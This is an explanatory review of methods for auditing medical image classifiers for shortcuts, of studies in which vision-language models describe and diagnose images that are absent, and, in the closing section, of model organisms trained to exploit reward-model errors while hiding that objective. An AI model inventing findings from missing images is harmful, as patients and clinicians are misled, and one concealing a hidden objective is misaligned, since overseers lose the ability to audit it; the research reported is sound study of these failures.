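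The audit also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. In another false alarm, a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin influenced the app.

Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, said in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that attribution maps are poorly suited to features such as texture and tone, because these can overlap in the same part of the image.

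#### Checking the colour result

Because colour can be changed precisely without a generative model, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the generated images alone because the edit changed only colour.

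The team did not test the other features as directly. How often dermatologists noticed a feature is also a poor measure of its importance, since a subtle change can have a large effect on a classifier. The sample was selective too, because the team kept an original only if the generated pairs for all five classifiers passed its quality checks. Only 92 of 889 ordinary photographs met that standard.

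### Features that are hard to edit

A clean edit, which changes only one feature of an image, can show whether the model's answer depends on that feature, at least for the images tested, whereas a probe can show only that the model encodes it.

Race cannot be edited this cleanly in an X-ray, because nobody knows which part of the image to mask or what visible change to request. An editor that learned the average difference between racial groups might also alter body size, the view of the chest or signs of disease, and any of these could change a diagnosis. Radiologists could not check the result, because they do only slightly better than chance at recognising race in X-rays. Running a race-recognition network on the edited image would show whether the network's prediction had changed, but not whether everything else had stayed the same.

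DeGrave and colleagues' approach does not require anyone to name a feature in advance, but a person still has to see and describe the difference between the two images. The researchers acknowledge that their audit may have missed patterns that only a network can recognise. DeGrave suggests that the racial information in X-rays may be such a pattern. People might learn to see it, or it might resemble the tiny, invisible alterations that can change a network's answer.

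## Planted shortcuts as a test of explanation methods

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a real diagnostic model uses. If an attribution map highlights the edge of an X-ray, the model may be using the edge, or the map may be wrong. A map that highlights only the lungs may mean that the model is sound, or it may have missed a shortcut. Researchers therefore test explanation methods by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training images of one class, train a model, and check whether the method reveals the cue.

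### Models with a known shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three types of explanation in this way in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagined an engineer who receives a finished arthritis detector and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

They trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted one of three cues in a single class, such as the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty:

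- a small tag with the letters "MGH", like a hospital's label
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which is hard to notice

Planting a cue does not guarantee that a model will use it, so the researchers measured each model's reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images without the cue that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and ran the model again:

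spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class after the cue is added | it predicted another class before).

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changed 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. A model counted as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The experiments therefore compare models that depend almost completely on a cue with models that it barely affects. Many real shortcuts probably fall between these extremes and would be harder to detect.

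The researchers then asked three questions about each type of explanation:

- *Known cue:* When the image contains the cue and the model relies on it, does the explanation point to the cue?
- *Unknown cue:* When the image does not contain the cue, does the explanation for a model with the shortcut differ from that for a normal model?
- *False alarm:* When the image contains the cue but the model ignores it, does the explanation point to the cue anyway?

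### Attribution maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution map. The simplest, the gradient, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients resembles the method DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 detectors, but it uses only a black image as a reference. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

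The researchers had placed the cue themselves, so they knew that an ideal map would highlight only the cue. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag, model uses it: similarity to ideal map | Tag, model ignores it: similarity to ideal map | Blur, model uses it: similarity to ideal map | Untagged images: similarity between tag model and normal model |
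|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

When the model used the tag, all four methods highlighted it fairly well, and the results for stripes were similar. None worked for the blurred background.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four at finding a tag that the model used, but also the most likely to highlight one that the model ignored. The problem was worse for dogs. Gradient maps from normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that used the tag. An auditor who saw a bright tag on such a map could not conclude that the model depended on it.

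The evidence on unknown cues is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut when the images lack the cue. Yet by their scale, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the shortcut may have changed the maps considerably. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, but the researchers do not report that comparison. In any case, the engineer in their example has no normal model for comparison and would have to recognise from the map alone that something was wrong.

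### Concept activation and training-point ranking

The other two types of explanation do not produce a picture of the important pixels. *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the auditor chooses. The auditor collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their internal representations from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction v in the network's internal space. For an image with internal representation h,

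sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to h) · v.

A positive value means that moving the representation towards the concept would raise the score for that class. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the team added the planted cues to these.

Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It struggled to detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the six anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between normal models and models with a shortcut, so an auditor who did not think to test for hospital tags would have seen nothing unusual.

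The researchers also examined a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

*Training-point ranking* identifies the training images that most affected the model's answer for a particular test image. It estimates how the loss on the test image would change if a training image had slightly more weight:

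influence = −(gradient of test loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of training loss),

where the gradients are with respect to the model's weights and H describes the curvature of the training loss. This calculation is unreliable for deep networks, so the team applied it to a simpler linear model that imitated the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

When a test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model had the shortcut. An auditor might notice this, but only after choosing a test image with the cue. The usual summary measure, the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, was misleading. A higher share is supposed to indicate a better explanation, but the share rose when the model had a shortcut, because the images with the cue all came from one class.

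### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, because a similarity score cannot show what a person would notice. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible unwanted cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

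| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts did not clearly reject the models that had them, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only participants who saw concept activation explanations rejected these models, and Adebayo and colleagues say this success applies only to visible cues.

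The explanations had some effect on the participants who received no warning. Their median rating for shortcut models was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, their median rating for normal models was still 4, so these explanations may have made them slightly suspicious of the shortcut models in particular. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from deploying a model. The study also does not show how well radiologists would do with X-rays, where they know better than most people which parts of an image should matter.

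### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain more information than these tests detected. They objected that Adebayo's team had used a different measure for each type of explanation, so nobody could compare the types directly.

They also found a problem with the similarity measure for maps. When they replaced the maps with random noise in a test on simple shapes, the known-cue score fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Adebayo's team had reported similarities below 0.005 for unrelated images, so the same score evidently means different things for different kinds of image.

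They instead train a classifier to predict, from a single explanation, whether the model that produced it has a shortcut. The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models that were not in its training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score for the random maps was 0.512.

The score rests on a result from information theory. For equal numbers of explanations from the two kinds of model, the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, measured in bits, is

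lowest loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If both kinds of model produced the same explanations, D would be 0 and the classifier could only guess. If their explanations never overlapped, D would be 1 and a perfect classifier would make no mistakes. In practice the classifiers were too imperfect to estimate D well, so the team reported accuracy instead.

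Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30 of each.

| Dataset and cue | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
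|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a model with a shortcut almost perfectly from a single map, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

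This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown cue. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the shortcut it was meant to detect, and an engineer who could train those models would already know the cue. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue and do not report whether one trained on stripes could detect squares. The classifier might also have picked up other differences between the two sets of models, such as how well they had learned the shapes.

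### What newer methods need in advance

Later researchers have tried to rely less on people spotting something odd in a map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares maps from three models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extended it. Delzer and Bender tested two other methods, SpRAy and CFKD, on small datasets with strong shortcuts. All four methods need some information or judgement from the auditor.

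| Method | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|
| OSCAR | Labels for one suspected attribute, and enough images to train a model on balanced data |
| Shortcut groups | The same, plus correct answers for some of the test images to estimate error rates |
| SpRAy | Someone who can tell which groups of maps reflect a shortcut |
| CFKD | An expert who can judge whether an edited image has really changed class |

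#### OSCAR

Suppose an auditor suspects that a pleural-effusion detector uses the patient's sex. OSCAR tests this in four steps:

1. Train one extra model to predict sex, and another to detect effusion from data in which effusion is equally common in both sexes.
2. Make attribution maps from all three models for the same test images, divide each map into regions, and rank the regions by importance.
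3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how closely the detector's ranking agrees with the sex model's ranking, beyond what the balanced model would predict.

The last step uses a partial correlation:

partial correlation = corr(detector's ranks − prediction from balanced model, sex model's ranks − prediction from balanced model).

Without this correction, the two rankings might agree simply because both models pay attention to the middle of the chest.

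Achara and colleagues planted the shortcut by choosing which patients to include. Of 10,000 CheXpert training images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, and the remaining 50 broke the pattern. They did the same with hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, and built a smaller set of brain scans in which Alzheimer's disease was correlated with sex.

The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the team added more images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for photographs. OSCAR therefore responded to how strongly the training data encouraged the shortcut, although the highest figures come from training data with a nearly perfect association.

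A probe's results differed much less between the biased and balanced models than OSCAR's did. For one of the two X-ray networks, the probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased model and 0.909 from the balanced one. OSCAR thus gave some information about the models' use of sex that the probe could not. But its evidence is still a correlation between maps, and the balanced model may also use sex to some extent.

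To check whether the regions mattered, the team reduced the influence of those linked to the shortcut and increased the influence of the others. On the photographs, one network's accuracy in its worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for the other. The team suggests that the procedure worked less well on X-rays because an effusion does not always appear in the same place.

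#### Groups of images with different shortcuts

OSCAR produces one ranking for the whole dataset, which could hide a cue that matters only in some images. Achara and colleagues therefore calculated the agreement separately for each image and sorted the images into eight overlapping groups with similar patterns. They tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and microscope images of lymph nodes, using a convolutional network and a transformer on each.

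On the X-rays, regions linked to sex tended to lie around the shadow of the breasts or below the lungs, while regions linked to effusion lay in the lungs. However, a highlighted region may be one that neither model uses, because the maps count a region as shared if both models rank it higher than expected or if both rank it lower.

The team then used half of the test images to estimate the error rate in each group and ranked the rest by risk. The riskiest 20% contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. The two combinations of class and attribute that were rare in training make up half of the balanced test set. If all the errors were spread evenly over them, choosing the same number of images from them at random would capture 40% of the errors. That would require knowing the correct class of every image, which the risk ranking does not need for the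 images it ranks. The ranking was only moderately stable, with between 26% and 53% of the selected images staying the same when the team retrained the models.

Covering parts of the images gave mixed evidence that the regions had the meaning the researchers assigned to them. For the convolutional network trained on bird photographs, covering regions linked to the real task lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering regions linked to the shortcut, the background, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. For the transformer trained on chest X-rays, covering random regions widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 23 points, about as much as covering the task regions did. Much of the effect on the X-ray model may have come from showing it damaged images.

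The method handles one attribute at a time. For unsuspected attributes, Achara and colleagues suggest first searching for subgroups with high error rates, for example with the DOMINO method that Bissoto and colleagues adapted.

#### Clustered maps and edited images

SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) is closer to a search for unknown cues because the auditor does not have to name a cue in advance. It makes an attribution map for every image, measures the similarity of each pair of maps and clusters them. Ideally, each cluster represents a different way the model reaches its answers. The auditor then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut.

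Delzer and Bender used nine versions of five datasets to test whether SpRAy could label images by their cue. In eight versions, they planted or strengthened an association between class and cue and kept only 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest combinations of class and cue had eight training and two validation images each. The ninth was a real set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which follicle size was a misleading guide to maturity.

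An output audit would have missed the problem in several of these models. One cancer detector had learned to tell two hospitals apart by the colour of their tissue images. It was 99% accurate on validation data where hospital and diagnosis were linked as they were in training, but only 55% accurate when every combination of the two was equally common.

SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions, including both versions of an artificial task whose cue was background brightness. It failed on both versions of the hair-colour task, where the cue was gender, which involves many parts of the face. Some of the successes required adjusting the settings extensively, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have achieved them.

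CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) uses edited images instead of maps. It changes each image just enough to reverse the model's answer, and an expert judges whether the image now belongs to the other class. If a model that detects smiles changes its answer after an edit that only darkens a watermark, the expert can see that the person's expression is the same. CFKD then adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

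Of the five correction methods in the study, CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine versions. It raised this figure from 51.1% to 94.5% in one version of the background-brightness task but brought no improvement in one version of the cancer task. A model trained on balanced data acted as the expert, so the study does not show how reliably a person would recognise a misleading edit. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, although the study tested it alongside methods from other teams.

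### Visible cues and suspected cues

Attribution maps have nevertheless helped in some real audits. Maps of COVID-19 detectors highlighted the left and right markers on the X-rays. Delzer and Bender also cite a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. In both cases the cue was a distinct object in a particular place, and a person who saw it highlighted could tell at once that it should not matter.

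When the shortcut is a blurred background, however, a map could at best highlight the background, without showing that its sharpness mattered. Maps are even less help with the racial information in chest X-rays, which has no known location or appearance.

An auditor's prior suspicion of a shortcut also matters. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the AI agents that identified chest-drain features in a sparse autoencoder had instructions that mentioned medical equipment. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning made concept activation useful but did not make the other two methods useful.

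Their test of unknown cues may understate how well explanation methods reveal visible ones, because it used only images without the cue. If a hospital's tag appears on every pre-puberty X-ray in the training data, it will also appear on those X-rays in an ordinary test set. An auditor looking through maps of that class would have a good chance of noticing the tag, even without suspecting it.

But an auditor would still need to check a highlighted tag, because the maps also highlighted tags that the models ignored. Once an auditor suspects a cue and can add it cleanly to other images, the spurious score is more informative than a map. Explanation methods would therefore be most useful for suggesting cues that nobody has thought of, but they have their weakest results on that task.

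## Multimodal models that answer questions about missing images

Most of the models described so far took only an image as input, so any shortcut had to be in the image. A *vision-language model* takes an image and text, such as a question, and writes an answer, so it can also use cues in the question's wording.

Developers usually score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images, questions and correct answers. VQA-RAD has questions about radiology images, MicroVQA has multiple-choice questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions with clinical images. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. This scoring is an output audit, and it measures visual skill only to the extent that the questions require the images.

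A simple check is to ask a model the questions without their images. This needs only black-box access and resembles Maguolo and Nanni's test of whether networks could classify COVID-19 X-rays with most of the lungs hidden. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tried it on the leading models of late 2025.

### Descriptions of absent images

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent each question to the models without an image and without mentioning that it was missing. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that did neither.

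The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In over 60% of cases on average, they described the missing images as if they could see them. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The descriptions were often very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

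The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, which made them more misleading than just leaving out the file. But some software adds such a line automatically, and the upload could then fail.

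### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. They defined the *mirage score* as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

For example, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (43.8%) correctly without images. With images its accuracy was 61.5%, so its mirage score was 43.8 ÷ 61.5 = 71%. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and tended to be highest for medical benchmarks.

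The formula does not correct for lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question has five options, random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Subtracting that from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images lowers its mirage score to 57%. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, where the researchers used only yes-or-no questions. A model with 75% accuracy on these questions when it has the images could get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random when it doesn't.

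The headline range also may not fit every model. The paper publishes counts for three benchmarks, and these give mirage scores of 63–71% for GPT-5.1 and 71–75% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but only 47–55% for Gemini-3-Pro. On two of the three, Gemini-3-Pro gained more accuracy from the images than it had without them, although the paper states that this never happened. The counts may come from a separate run.

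### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about X-rays from the text of the questions alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out ReXVQA questions it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

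The researchers attribute the result to hidden cues in the benchmark's text and structure but did not isolate them. Several kinds of cue are plausible. A question that asks where an effusion is reveals that there is one, and some locations are more common than others. Wrong options may be implausible, or may differ in style from the correct one if a language model wrote them. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn many such patterns, and held-out questions from the same benchmark will contain them too, just as a random test split contains the same printed mark as the training data.

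The radiologists had no comparable practice with the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about who reads X-rays better. But it shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without any ability to read X-rays.

### Guessing and stated reasoning

Benchmark developers already knew that some questions could be answered from the text alone. To find them, they often told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, comparing this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, telling it to guess lowered accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five.

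They suggest that an instruction to guess makes the model more cautious, so that it reasons only from obvious clues in the question. Without the instruction, it answers as it would with an image and also draws on patterns learned from similar questions. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine the model's internals. The instruction also asked for a reason for the chosen answer, which could have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, developers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that a model can answer without the image.

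The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the difference either. Without an image, a model usually described visual features that would justify its answer, in much the same terms as when it had one, and rarely mentioned a clue in the wording. The text-only model also produced convincing visual explanations, having learned from written ones.

### Testing whether a model ignores the image

A high score without images shows that the questions give away many of their answers, but a model may still use an image when it has one. Two models could each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 80 with them, even if one used every image, which usually agreed with the text, and the other used images for only ten questions. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. GPT-5.1 scored almost 18 percentage points higher on MicroVQA with images than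 without them, which shows that it used at least some of them.

A better test keeps the question fixed and replaces the image with one that changes the correct answer. The model's answer should change if it relies on the image, but not if it relies on the text. This counterfactual input changes the whole image, whereas RoentMod and similar editors alter one part of it.

*ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange et al., 2026) swapped images in this way for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. The study used 3,199 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and asked the model 14 questions about each, with and without the radiologist's report. Swapping the X-ray changed 20.9% of the answers when the model had no report, but only 4.3% when it did. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

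Most swaps should not have changed the answer, because the recorded label for the finding differed in only 9,347 of the 44,786 trials. With an earlier version of the prompt and the report present, the answer changed in 4.3% of trials where the label changed and 4.8% of trials where it did not, so the few changes did not follow the recorded label. The labels come from written reports and contain errors, but this is still good evidence that the model relied mainly on the text. Relying on the report may be reasonable when it is correct.

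Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, removed the image gradually instead, adding noise or blur in steps until it was black. Of three models, only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clear images to track how they declined. They looked for the first step at which it gave confident, correct answers no more often than it would have been right by always choosing the most common answer. At that step, it still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and type of damage, although it could abstain. Some of those answers may still have had visual support, since the threshold describes the set of images as a whole.

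### Newer models

Several groups have since tested newer models, with mixed results. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models to make a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan or picture of a mole. Each prompt claimed that an image was attached, and most described the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra ran each of the 36 combinations of patient and image type 100 times.

GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at most 3% of responses to any combination. Claude's failures depended heavily on the wording. For a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses, but it always declined when Vohra wrote "skin lesion". In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, the written reasoning noted that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still listed melanoma, which software that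 reads only that field would pass on.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image, or a real image from another question. They reported mirages as a share of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so this share could not exceed 75%. The table converts their figures to shares of the inputs with a black or wrong image.

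| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The first column counts responses that expressed no uncertainty, and the second counts images that the model wrongly classified as relevant. The figures in the first column are probably too high, because a response that correctly described the wrong image would also count. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar automated judge against human labels and found that only about 48% of the responses it flagged were real mirages. Even so, the second column suggests that these models can often recognise an unsuitable image but do not check for one unless asked.

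There is also some evidence that newer models use the images they receive. In *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 handled uncertainty worse when the researchers removed the image, while two other models hardly changed.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, but developers still use the same benchmarks. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 80.2% accuracy on the MedXpertQA-MM questions that the model answered. Without a score for the same questions with the images removed, readers cannot tell how much of that accuracy depends on the images.

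### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for removing questions that leak their answers from an existing benchmark:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
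4. Score all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
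| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Cleaning removed about three quarters of the questions, but not all of them leaked their answers. Three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions. The remaining questions are more likely to be very difficult, to have a wrong official answer, or to have wording that points to the wrong option. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below 20% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA.

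The cleaned scores therefore do not measure visual ability directly, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning. They emphasise that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes involved second and third place. The new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be due to chance.

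Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that cleaning the text can solve only part of the problem. They propose that some mirages come from cues in the question, while in others the model forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Their probes could predict from a model's internal activity whether a response to a real image was "mirage-like", meaning that the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. But a response would also get this label if the model read the image and reached the answer that the question's wording suggested, so the probes do not show whether the model ignored the image.

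### Benchmarks that alter the text

Other benchmarks from 2026 keep the image and change the words. One of them, *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026), contains 65,464 tests, each with an image and two captions. One caption is correct, and the other replaces a single medical term with a random one from the same category, such as one body part with another. Four specialised medical models that did well on standard benchmarks could not reliably choose the correct caption.

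These failures suggest that the models lack some basic medical knowledge or cannot connect it to an image. A pass would be harder to interpret because the replacements are random. Most of the wrong captions make no medical sense, so a good language model could reject many of them without the image. Medical-Checklist therefore needs the same check with the images removed.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) presents Multi-Med, a set of 1,000 questions that separately tests several ways text can mislead a model. GPT-4o, an older model, handled 99.2% of questions correctly when the image was of an entirely different kind from the one in the question, but only 34.4% when the image was suitable and the question made an explicit false claim about it. A model can thus detect an obvious mismatch and still rely on the text over the image.

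### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the advantage of the best model that reads images over the best one that reads only questions is

loss without image − loss with image = information the image adds once the question is known.

If a question's wording alone makes "yes" 95% likely and the image determines the answer, reading the image reduces the loss by only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing images, so the loss never rewards a model for declining to answer.

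The researchers therefore trained models on each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The target response for the last three was to decline to answer. They had first trained the component that connects the image encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

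| Input | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage rate | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirage rate | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirage rate | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Mirage rates fell for all ten models tested, but the choice of training data mattered. Further training on questions with only the right images raised Qwen's overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%, and adding unanswerable questions about those images still left it at 77%. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, where the model has to read the image closely to notice the mistake.

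## Language models with planted hidden behaviours

A language model can behave well for reasons its developers did not intend. Developers often train it to write responses that score highly with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how people would rate each response. The reward model makes mistakes, but where it is right, a language model that has learned to help people will give much the same answers as one that has learned to get high scores from the reward model. An output audit that covers only those cases cannot distinguish the two.

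Researchers test auditing methods on *model organisms*, models in which they have planted a behaviour, much as others planted hospital tags in X-ray classifiers. Auditors who do not know the behaviour then try to find it.

### A model that exploited errors in reward models

The best-known of these tests is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of its training used invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate and disliking responses that recommend seeing a doctor. The second stage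 taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors in its answers without revealing that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues used the other five errors to test what the model had learned. They had never trained it to exploit these errors, but it did so anyway, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It seems to have learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and to have applied it to errors it had encountered only in the documents.

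*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Training it to exploit the other errors also made it exploit the five held-out ones more often. This is some evidence that the original model was not just imitating what the documents described.

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams that did not know its objective. Three teams had access to the model and its training data, and all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

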